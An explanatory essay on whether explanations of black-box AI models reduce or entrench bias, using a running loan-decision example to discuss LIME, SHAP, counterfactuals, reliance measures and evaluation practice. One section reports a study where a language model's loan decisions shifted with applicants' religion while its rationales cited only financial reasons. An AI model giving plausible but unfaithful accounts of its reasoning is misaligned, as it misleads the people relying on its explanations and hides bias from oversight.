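# Do explanations of black-box AI models reduce or entrench bias in human judgement?

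## Black-box models, explanations and two kinds of bias

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is research that tries to give people understandable reasons for the outputs of AI models. The idea is older, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date its rise as an organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme to fund it. AI models now advise on loans, diagnoses and parole, and the people who receive the advice often cannot tell what it is based on. Explaining the advice is meant to help them judge when to follow it, but an explanation may persuade them even when the advice is bad.

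One loan application serves as the example throughout. An applicant who earns £30,000 a year asks a bank for credit. The bank's model scores the application and returns "refuse", and a loan officer sees this advice and makes the final decision. The model is a black box to her because she can see its inputs and output but not how it gets from one to the other. Models can be opaque because of their size, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes modern ones as webs of millions of interdependent variables. Companies also keep their models secret because they regard them as trade secrets and fear that applicants will game them. Opacity depends on the observer too, and the model's engineers may understand it better than the officer does.

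The bank could switch to a model simple enough to read, such as a table of points, though researchers disagree about what "interpretable" means. Or it could keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation. After the model produces an output, either a separate method explains it or the model itself does so in words.

### What the loan officer might see

The most common kind of explanation is feature attribution, which gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output up or down. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, one of the two dominant methods, in *Why Should I Trust You?* The software makes many copies of the application with some items removed and runs each copy through the finished model. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the outputs, counting the copies closest to the real application most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They might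 show, for example, that low income counted towards refusal and a steady job towards approval. The sum describes the model's behaviour only for applications similar to this one. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model behaves too irregularly even within that range, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, a method that explains how a model's prediction for one case differs from its average prediction. In an invented example, loan applicants score 70 points on average and one applicant scores 40. SHAP divides the 30-point gap among the inputs using a rule from game theory. Applicants with this person's income score 60 on average, and applicants with the same debts score 62. If income is considered first, it accounts for 10 points and debts for the other 20. If debts are considered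 first, they account for 8 points and income for 22. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives income 16 points and debts 14. These two figures look complete because they add up to the whole gap, but a loan officer cannot see from them that 12 of the 30 points arise only because low income and high debts occur together.

A saliency map is a feature attribution for images, shown as a heat map over the picture. Loan decisions rarely depend on images, but the bank might use a model that values a house from a photograph. If the brightest patch on the map covers the neighbour's car, the officer has reason to doubt the valuation.

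A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. In Wachter and colleagues' example, the applicant on £30,000 would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. This can be found by varying the inputs and watching the output, without opening the model. Wachter and colleagues were thinking more of the applicant than the officer, and wanted people to be able to understand a decision, contest it, or change something before applying again. Ideally the explanation names the smallest change that flips the outcome, but several counterfactuals can be true at once. This can hide bias, because a different postcode might also have secured the loan, and an officer who reads only about the income has no reason to suspect the postcode.

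Example-based explanations show similar past cases. The officer might see four earlier applicants with about the same income and debts, three of whom stopped paying. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, classifies such cases as answers to "what else?", feature attributions as answers to "why?" and counterfactuals as answers to "how to?". The officer can judge whether the resemblance is close, but she does not learn which similarities affected the model's output.

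The last kind of explanation is the written rationale, which gives reasons in ordinary prose and now usually comes from a language model. The officer reads, for example, that the applicant's debts are high for the income and leave little margin if earnings fall. Sometimes the prose only restates scores that another method has computed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one language model turns SHAP scores into a narrative and another grades it. In other cases the language model explains a recommendation it made itself, which researchers call a self-explanation. A language model can also write its reasoning before its answer, so "after the fact" describes such explanations only loosely. The difference is slight for the officer, because in either case nothing about how the explanation was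 produced guarantees that it is true.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that earlier work had often confused. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model actually did. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person. They give the example of a judge who reads a model's forecast of reoffending with an explanation, and believes the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case, because an unconvincing one would have made the judge more cautious.

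In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model refused the first application and approved the second. Neither rationale gave religion as a reason. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, described as decisive in the refusal and as outweighed by other strengths in the approval. Over 2,500 applications, the net effect was a modest 3.7 percentage points in favour of minority religions. Still, a loan officer who read either rationale would have seen a plausible financial argument and no sign that the sentence about religion had changed the result.

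Explanations of black-box models inevitably lose some faithfulness. Afroogh and colleagues point out that if a simpler account matched the original model completely, people could read the account instead and the model would no longer be a black box. Language models also tend towards plausible explanations. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) attribute this to training on an enormous amount of human writing and then on human ratings of the models' answers, both of which teach the models to produce reasoning that sounds right to people. Readers are poor at telling faithful explanations from merely plausible ones. An experiment in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that users rated explanations generated independently of the model's reasoning as more helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer than the model's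 own reasoning traces.

It is still unclear how serious a problem unfaithful self-explanations are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) calls their faithfulness questionable and doubts that existing tests of faithfulness suit them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They found that self-explanations from 18 models helped AI observers predict what the explained model would do in similar cases, although 5 to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading.

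Faithfulness also does not determine whether an explanation is useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with it, because the silly-looking explanations would lead them to reject the wrong answers, even though the highlights would reflect nothing that the model did. Conversely, a faithful explanation of a prejudiced model describes the prejudice accurately but does no good unless the reader notices and objects.

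### Errors of reasoning and unequal treatment

"Bias" has two meanings in this subject. One is cognitive bias, a systematic error in how a person reasons. Automation bias, also called overreliance, is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong. *Show me the evidence* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. The opposite error is underreliance, or rejecting correct advice, which *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes as potentially just as harmful.

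Confirmation bias is giving more weight to information that agrees with what one already believes. If the officer thinks the self-employed are bad risks, a list of reasons headed "self-employed" convinces her that she is right. If the list contradicts her, she may explain it away, a response to feature attributions that Fok and Weld (2023) observe in *In Search of Verifiability*. Anchoring bias is relying too heavily on whatever one sees first. If an explanation appears before the officer has formed her own view, she may start from it and adjust, usually by too little.

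The other meaning is social: systematically different treatment of people by sex, race, age or another group. This bias may come from the model, which can use a protected feature such as sex directly or use a proxy feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for one. It may also come from the officer, who may judge two identical files differently, or from both. The Harvard Business School AI Institute describes an experiment by the economist Alex Chan in which people acting as loan officers wanted the AI's predictions but avoided explanations that might have revealed unfairness.

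Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift that an attribute causes. Their list includes preferences by gender and ethnicity, as well as a preference for formally worded applications. Not every such shift is unfair, and they leave fairness to a separate judgement.

An explanation can reduce one kind of bias while increasing another. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 20 sound applicants, ten from a loan officer's own ethnic group and ten from another. Without explanations, she follows every refusal. With them, she overturns eight of the refusals in her own group, because she considers "short credit history" a technicality, but only two in the other group, where the same reason confirms what she expected. Her automation bias has halved, since she now follows ten wrong refusals instead of 20. But the wrong refusals, which used to be split evenly, now number two in her own group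 and eight in the other.

The opposite can also happen. Suppose an officer overrides the model on hunches that mostly favour her own group. After reading a fluent rationale for every decision, she is persuaded to drop the hunches and always follow the model. If the model treats the groups alike, her unequal treatment disappears, but she also accepts all the model's mistakes.

For errors of reasoning, the usual goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Reliance is behaviour, unlike trust, which is a state of mind, so someone can say they trust a system and still override it. In lending, appropriate reliance depends on how the bank defines "right". If it counts a refusal as right because it matches past decisions, then following the model appropriately will repeat any prejudice in those decisions.

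### What explanations might do to a decision

Ribeiro and colleagues make the optimistic case that explanations let people catch a model's errors. People know things the model doesn't, and they can use that knowledge to reject a prediction once they see what it rests on. A doctor might see that a model counted sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, then decide whether those reasons are good enough. The benefit should be greatest when a model relies on something clearly irrelevant. They mention a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was closely correlated with the diagnosis, a flaw that is very hard to spot from predictions alone but obvious in a list of reasons.

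They also deliberately built a bad image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The number of students who trusted it fell from 10 of 27 to 3 after they saw explanations, but those students had training in machine learning, which a loan officer probably lacks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) adds newer evidence that explanations can help. Written explanations on law-school admission questions were associated with more agreement when the AI was right and more recovery when it was wrong, though people still recovered from fewer than half of its errors.

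Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, argue that explanations persuade people whether or not they are true. The quality of a person's explanation is a fair guide to its accuracy, they reason, because a colleague who is unsure hesitates and hedges. A language model writes equally fluent prose for right and wrong answers, but readers still treat fluency as evidence, so the explanation makes them trust whatever advice it accompanies more. The paragraph about debts and thin margins reads just as well for an applicant who would have repaid in full. If this is correct, better-written explanations do more harm when the advice is wrong.

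Fok and Weld argue that the value of an explanation depends on whether the reader can use it to check the AI's answer. If an AI reports only that a maze has a way through, a person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws the path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and catch the AI's mistakes, even if there are many. Few real decisions are this easy to check. In Fok and Weld's review of earlier studies, lending was among the tasks where the explanations allowed no such check, because a list of influential inputs describes how the model decided but doesn't show whether the applicant would repay. How faithfully the explanation describes the model then matters little to the person deciding, though it may matter a good deal to an engineer debugging the model.

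Fok and Weld treat checkability as a matter of degree. For example, the loan officer can catch a typing error by comparing the stated income with a payslip, but she cannot check a forecast about the next five years.

Much of the disagreement is about how often wrong advice comes with an obviously wrong explanation. Anyone can see that snow in a photo is not a reason to label an animal a wolf. If most errors come with explanations like that, explanations can help people notice and reject bad advice. If most errors are instead explained by the same plausible references to debts and income as correct advice, the explanations won't help a loan officer spot them.

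### With and without the explanation

To isolate the effect of explanations, researchers need to compare people who receive AI advice with an explanation against people who receive the same advice without one. Comparing them with people who have no AI at all mixes the effect of the advice with the effect of the explanation. In Haag's meta-analysis, which pooled results from 27 articles, explained AI advice improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations over no AI, but by only 0.09 over AI advice alone.

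Average accuracy can still mislead. Suppose the model is right on 80 applications out of 100, and the officer follows 70% of its advice without being able to tell good advice from bad. She decides 62 cases correctly: 56 by following right advice and 6 by overriding wrong advice. If an explanation makes her follow 90% of the advice, right or wrong, she decides 74 cases correctly, but the number of model errors she catches drops from 6 to 2. If the model were right on only 40 applications, the same shift would lower her score from 46 to 42. Fok and Weld point out that, in general, blind trust looks like good judgement as long as the AI is better than the human.

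Results should therefore be reported separately for correct and incorrect AI advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this, and found that explanations made people agree more often with correct advice but did not measurably change how often they overrode incorrect advice. Marusich and colleagues found that explanations, compared with predictions alone, increased reliance on both correct and incorrect predictions, with no meaningful gain in accuracy.

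Detecting social bias also requires separating the results by applicant group. The officer who cut her wrongful refusals from 20 to ten would pass every test described so far, and only a separate count for each group would reveal the figures of two and eight.

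## What counts as an explanation, and how explanations are tested

The most direct way to test an explanation is to count right and wrong decisions for each group, but most researchers instead either check whether the explanation matches the model or ask people whether they find it clear. Their tests differ partly because they have never agreed on what explanations are for.

### One word for several aims

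Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that researchers kept calling models "interpretable" without defining the word. He sorted their reasons for wanting such models into five aims: to have grounds for trusting a model, to find clues about causes in the world, to look for signs of whether the model would work in new circumstances, to get useful information beyond the output, and to check that decisions were fair.

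An explanation can serve one of these aims and fail another. Lipton cites a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die. Fewer of these patients had in fact died, because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. An explanation showing that the model links asthma to lower risk is useful for understanding the model. But a hospital that concluded asthma itself lowers risk, and gave these patients less care, would endanger them.

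A supposedly readable model may be readable in only one sense. A person might be able to work through the whole calculation, understand each part separately, or know that the training procedure behaves predictably. If a points table has 500 rows in plain English, a person can understand each row but can't work through the whole calculation. Lipton therefore denies that simple kinds of model are always more interpretable than neural networks. He adds that human brains aren't transparent in any of these senses, yet people routinely explain their decisions afterwards, sometimes dishonestly. University admissions staff have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify their choices, when these reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune a model's explanations to please people could make them misleading in the same way. Lipton asks anyone who offers a post-hoc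 explanation to state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

The vocabulary is still unsettled. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) concludes from the literature that interpretability answers "why?" and explainability answers "how?", but it also cites a definition of an explanation as the answer to a "why" question.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose paper Pedeferri (2021) summarises in *Against Interpretability*, thinks researchers could mostly do without the concept of interpretability. If "interpretable" has no precise meaning for algorithms, nobody can check whether a technical method makes them interpretable. People also usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, which they can often pursue directly. For example, a bank that worries about discriminating against women can compare its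 refusals and errors for women and men without explaining any of them. On this view, interpretability is one possible solution to problems such as discrimination, and people who speak of a "black box problem" wrongly treat the lack of it as the problem itself.

One reply is that people can't always specify what they want well enough to test for it. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a person can understand. They argue that it is needed because of "incompleteness", which they distinguish from uncertainty. A bank can estimate the chance that an applicant will default, but it can't list in advance every way of being unfair. Comparing women with men detects only sex discrimination, whereas an explanation might reveal a proxy feature that nobody had thought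 to check.

Group statistics are also of little use to an individual. An applicant who suspects that the bank has her income wrong needs to know whether income mattered, and Lipton argues that an explanation meant for contesting a decision must make falsifiable claims. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, takes a position between Krishnan and the enthusiasts. He argues that opacity in medical AI is a problem insofar as it may stop people from ensuring that a model works beyond its original setting, or from making the best decisions with it. He therefore accepts that there is a black box problem but, like Krishnan, judges any remedy by its purpose.

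### The case for giving up

Afroogh and colleagues want researchers to stop trying to explain black-box models to the people who use them. They argue that readers mistake feature attributions, which describe the model, for facts about the world. If LIME lists age as important in a loan decision, that doesn't mean age affects whether people repay, because the model may only be repeating a historical bias in its data.

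They also argue that explaining a model with a simpler, imperfect one leads to an endless regress, because people would need a third model to explain how the simpler one relates to the original, then a fourth, and so on. This argument is weak because a partial explanation can be useful even if its gaps are unexplained, provided someone has measured how often it misleads people.

Their alternative is verification, in which qualified experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, then certify it. They compare this to paracetamol, which people have used safely for decades although scientists don't fully understand how it works. The comparison suits the decision to adopt a system better than decisions about single cases. A certified loan model will still be wrong about some applicants, and the loan officer has to work out which ones. Lending models are also hard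 to verify, because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, share much of the diagnosis but want to repair the field. They argue that researchers should have decided what their methods were meant to achieve before inventing them. Engineers also built neural networks before anyone had a theory of them, but rising accuracy showed that they were making progress. *Position* says that research on explanations has no such signal.

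### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted tests of explanations by how closely they resemble real use. In the most demanding kind, real users do the real task. For example, loan officers would decide real applications with the explanations in front of them, and researchers would count errors and cases of discrimination. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the results with how much an explanation from another person would have helped.

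A cheaper test is to give ordinary people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting the model's output from an explanation, or saying what would have to change to get a different output. Ordinary people are easier to recruit than bankers or doctors, and researchers can control the difficulty of the task. But predicting the model's output perfectly shows only that someone understands the model, not that they can tell when it is wrong.

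The cheapest tests involve no people. Researchers compute a measurable stand-in for an explanation's quality, such as how few inputs it lists. Faithfulness checks that run on the model alone are also tests of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, but also accept them when a method is immature or when experiments with people would be unethical.

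They left open which simpler tests predict success in real use. To find out, they imagined a table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and people's performance in each cell. Every cell would need its own experiment, so they also guessed at what might make tasks alike, such as how much time people have and how expert they are. They also guessed that a reason for one decision helps someone who needs to justify it, while detecting social bias may require a view of the model's general patterns. If so, a loan officer who reads one explanation at a time is badly placed to notice prejudice, however good each explanation is.

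### One explanation, four tests

The tests can give very different results. In an invented example, a bank's model relies heavily on income over the past 12 months, and its explanation for many refusals is "low income".

The bank's engineers test faithfulness first. When they replace the applicant's income with an average figure and run the model again, the score rises from 40 to 64. Replacing the inputs that the explanation ranks as unimportant barely changes the score, so the explanation passes. The bank then asks its loan officers how satisfied they are, and they rate the explanation 6 out of 7 for clarity. Their agreement with the statement "I can trust this system" rises from 4 to 5.5 on the same scale, so all three results are good.

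For the last test, the officers judge 100 past loans for which the bank already knows who repaid. The model's advice is right on 70 and wrong on 30.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 70) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong advice overridden (of 30) | 18 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 78 | 72 |

Many of the wrong refusals concerned parents who had just returned from leave. Their income over the past year was low, but they were back on full pay. When officers saw no explanation, these refusals puzzled them, so they checked the file and found the leave. Once "low income" was given as the reason, the refusals looked reasonable and the officers stopped checking. The explanation was true, clear and reassuring, but it made their decisions worse. If most of these parents were women, the extra errors fell mainly on women, even though the model never used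 sex as an input.

Afroogh and colleagues describe a real case in which two kinds of test gave conflicting results. A language model chose protocols for brain scans, and heat maps marked the words that had influenced its choices. Removing the marked words sharply reduced the model's performance, so the maps passed a standard test of faithfulness. Expert reviewers, however, found that the maps often missed the clinically decisive terms and highlighted generic ones. Afroogh and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell what went wrong. The model may have relied on the wrong words, the maps may have misrepresented which words it relied on, or the removal test may have captured only part of what drove the output.

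Trust ratings may not distinguish useful explanations from useless ones. Afroogh and colleagues cite research in which people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. A method may therefore raise trust merely by putting some text on the screen.

### How many papers test explanations on people

In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to design a search of Scopus, a large research database. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, excluding reviews, workshop papers and anything not in English. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested testing on people. Three team members scored each of the 253 papers. They found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a test on people, 109 did not, and 16 were off topic. The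 team had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where they work.

The true share is almost certainly higher than 0.7%. The search looked for words like "human" or "user" just before words like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". It left out the common terms "user study" and "participants", so it missed abstracts that used only those, and Suh and colleagues counted every unmatched paper as untested. They reply that even a tenfold correction would bring the figure only to 7%. Still, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Position*, analysed 607 explainable-AI papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh and colleagues found.

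Counts at leading conferences are higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 and found that 11% included user studies. That figure is approximate, because they had a language model answer 20 questions about each paper and checked only 25 of its answers by hand, agreeing with 88%. An earlier review by Meike Nauta and colleagues, cited by Suh and colleagues, found that about one in five of 300 conference papers tested explanations with users. In all these counts, most papers don't test their explanations on people. Tests that don't need participants are far more common, and 56% of the papers in the Moshkovitz sample claimed to have tested faithfulness.

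Researchers who don't test a method with people often think it is obviously explainable. Suh and colleagues read papers that called a method explainable because it used everyday language or kept its explanations short. Some of the tests that did involve people were weak. Researchers asked only whether the method was explainable, yes or no, or compared it with an alternative full of grammatical mistakes. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

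The same habits appear among people who use these methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project, and 20 had wanted their explanations to increase trust. Only four had run a user study, while eight had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped at least moderately. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer the survey, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge, but people can also find a tool helpful without knowing whether its output is true.

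### Measures of trust and reliance

Researchers who test people still have to choose what to measure. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is a behaviour, which they usually measure from people's decisions. Someone with a low trust score may still rely on the model, for example an officer who distrusts it but has to use it.

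Researchers use several competing measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. It is easy to compute, but an officer who would have reached the same answers alone scores as highly as one who copies the AI. The switch fraction avoids this problem because people decide once before they see the AI's advice. It is the share of initial disagreements in which they then change their answer to match the AI's.

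Unlike these two measures, overreliance and underreliance depend on whether the AI was right. Raees and Papangelis give one version in which overreliance is the number of correct first answers that people change to wrong ones because of the advice, divided by all initial disagreements. Underreliance is the number of wrong final answers that people give despite correct advice, divided by the same total.

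The invented counts below compare two interfaces, each used by loan officers for 100 decisions. With each interface, the officers initially disagree with the AI on 40 cases. The AI is right in 20 of these cases and the officers are right in the other 20.

| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (of 20) | 16 | 10 |
| Switched when the AI was wrong (of 20) | 12 | 2 |
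| Switch fraction | 28 of 40 (70%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
| Overreliance | 12 of 40 (30%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Underreliance | 4 of 40 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |
| Right final answers | 24 of 40 (60%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

Researchers who want people to take up AI advice would prefer Interface A, which also has less underreliance, while those worried about automation bias would prefer Interface B. B also yields more correct answers here, though it might not with different counts. A paper that reports only the switch fraction could present the worse interface as a success.

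Studies define even "overreliance" differently. Suppose that in ten more cases the officers' first answers and the AI's advice are both wrong, and the officers keep their answers. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, these cases count as overreliance because the officers accepted wrong advice. With Interface A, the officers would then have followed wrong advice in 22 of 30 cases, or 73%, rather than the 30% in the table. Under the newer "appropriateness" view, from 2023, the ten cases don't count because the advice didn't change the officers' answers. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two a third approach, so readers can't safely compare their headline figures.

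The newer view uses two measures. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, which is 16 of 20 for Interface A. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, which is 8 of 20 for Interface A. Separating the two shows that Interface A makes people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to reject wrong advice.

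These measures require people to answer before they see the advice, as they did in 20 of the 22 experiments. Many real systems show the advice straight away. A loan officer who has written down "approve" before seeing the advice may defend that answer more stubbornly than one who has not. Twenty of the experiments also used novices, mostly crowd workers hired online, and Raees and Papangelis doubt that novices are good substitutes for professionals with something at stake.

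### Attempts at a standard

No standard test is generally accepted, though several groups have proposed checklists. In *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2025) propose a 14-item checklist for medical AI, based on a qualitative study and earlier research. They call it provisional and plan to follow it with a Delphi process, in which a panel of experts works towards agreement over repeated rounds.

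Developers who use CLIX-M first state what the explanations are for. Clinicians then rate on four-point scales whether an explanation is relevant to the task, whether it fits clinical reasoning and whether they can act on it. Brankovic and colleagues advise against adding these ratings into a single score. Developers also compare explanations with a known right answer where one exists, and report how much the explanations vary between methods and whether they capture causes. Further items cover bias, the sources of the model's errors and the limits of the explanations.

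But no item requires a team to compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations, or to count how often clinicians follow wrong advice. A team could complete all 14 items without learning whether its explanations help. The bank's "low income" explanation would probably do well on a lending version of the list, because it is relevant, sensible and true to the model.

The rating for fit with clinical reasoning carries a further risk. Brankovic and colleagues value such explanations partly because they increase trust, but an explanation that matches a clinician's reasoning will also match any mistakes in it. For the fairness item, developers look for signs that race or gender has too much influence on the model's predictions, but nobody has to check whether clinicians treat groups of patients differently after reading the explanations.

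Brankovic and colleagues also recommend that dashboards for users show only highly relevant factors that someone can act on, with others as optional context at most. Their example is a long hospital stay, which predicts that a patient will get worse but which doctors can't undo. Clinicians can't act on a patient's race either, so a dashboard that followed this recommendation might never show them that race had influenced the prediction.

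## What mathematics and computer tests show about explanations

Even a loan officer who wants to catch prejudice, reads every explanation carefully and understands it perfectly can find only what the explanation contains. Researchers can study what explanations contain without recruiting participants, either mathematically or by building a model with a known flaw and checking whether its explanations reveal the flaw.

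### One model, two sets of scores

SHAP, which divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, uses a formula called the Shapley value. For input i, out of n inputs in all, the score is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S is a set of known inputs, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the model's average output when only those inputs are known. The second bracket is the change in the average output when input i also becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The sum covers every set S that leaves out i. With two inputs, the first bracket is always one half, so the score is the average of what an input adds when it comes first and when it comes second.

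The formula leaves open how to average over the unknown inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a two-input example to show how much this choice matters. In a lending version of it, a model that never uses race refuses everyone from postcode 1 and approves everyone from postcode 0. Half the applicants live in each postcode. Everyone in postcode 1 belongs to racial group 1, and everyone in postcode 0 belongs to group 0. If a refusal counts as 1 and an approval as 0, the average output is 0.5. An applicant from postcode 1 gets an output of 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and the formula divides this gap between postcode and race.

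One version of SHAP varies the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. When only race is known, it pairs group 1 with both postcodes equally often, even though no applicant from group 1 lives in postcode 0, so the average output stays at 0.5. The other version keeps the correlation in the data. It pairs group 1 only with postcode 1, so the average output rises to 1.

| | Inputs varied independently | Inputs kept correlated |
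|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average output, only postcode known | 1 | 1 |
| Average output, only race known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Score for postcode | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Score for race | 0 | 0.25 |

In the independent version, postcode adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, so postcode scores 0.5 and race scores 0. In the correlated version, whichever input comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.25. Both pairs of scores follow the formula and add up to 0.5, yet the same model seems to ignore race in the first version and use it in the second.

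No reader could tell from either pair of scores how the model treats the two groups. The zero for race is correct, because the model does not use race in its calculation, but the model refuses every applicant in group 1 and nobody else. The zero would reassure anyone who did not recognise postcode as a stand-in for race. The correlated scores suggest a problem, but a model that used race directly and ignored postcode would get the same scores. The bank could see the disparity by comparing the two groups' refusal rates, which are 100% and 0%.

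Researchers disagree about which version of SHAP is right. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP to account for correlations between inputs, but approximated it by assuming the inputs are independent, which makes it easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the correct method, because an explanation should show what happens to the output when someone changes an input, and changing the race on a form does not change the postcode.

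Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice between the independent and correlated versions depends on the purpose. They trained a model on real loans and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-scoring inputs to the average. The model's estimate of their default risk fell much further when the independent version had picked the inputs. The correlated version did better at a scientific task, finding which of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response to a cancer drug. It can also give a score to an input that the model does not use. Body mass index received credit in a mortality model that did not include it, because it was correlated with inputs such as waist size. Chen and colleagues suggest that this could expose a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive characteristic, though they concede that a simple check of correlations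 would also work.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions of SHAP agree only when the inputs are independent of one another. Income, debts, age and postcode are never independent, so a loan officer who sees a chart labelled "SHAP" needs to know which version produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions.

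### Proofs that scores can mislead

Applicants and auditors often want to know what would happen if one input changed a little, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that a large family of methods, those that are both "complete" and "linear", cannot reliably answer such questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the gap between the prediction and the average. It is linear if, when a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, each input gets the score it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a reference case to the real one.

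Completeness is a large part of the problem. Suppose income is a model's only input, the average applicant gets 50 points, and an applicant earning £30,000 gets 40. Completeness then requires the explanation to give income a score of −10, whatever the model does near £30,000. One model might give this applicant more points if she earned £31,000 and another might give her fewer, but both would produce the same explanation.

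The theorem generalises this example. A test might use only the scores to determine whether a model's output rises or falls with income near a given case. It would have one success rate for rising models and another for falling ones. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two rates, each measured on the model of that kind on which the test is least accurate, can never add up to more than 100%, the same total as tossing a coin.

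This is a worst-case result across all the models that a rich family, such as neural networks, could contain. It does not apply to simple linear models, and the models that banks train might be easier to explain than the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of which concerned credit approval. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. LIME and other methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance.

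They propose instead changing the model's inputs many times and recording the outputs. They calculate that, for a model with ten inputs and an output that changes smoothly, about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of the cases where the model is sensitive, with no false alarms. That is feasible for a bank with a short application form, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Counterfactual explanations also come from running the model on altered inputs, so the theorem does not apply to them.

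*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary feature attributions fail even for some very simple functions with only one group of correlated inputs. It proposes scoring groups of inputs together. For a bank, that might mean one score for income and debts combined.

### Methods that disagree about the same case

If one explanation method can mislead, a careful bank might run several and compare them. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 22 of 25 data scientists said they almost always did this, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. They cared less about the exact scores than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

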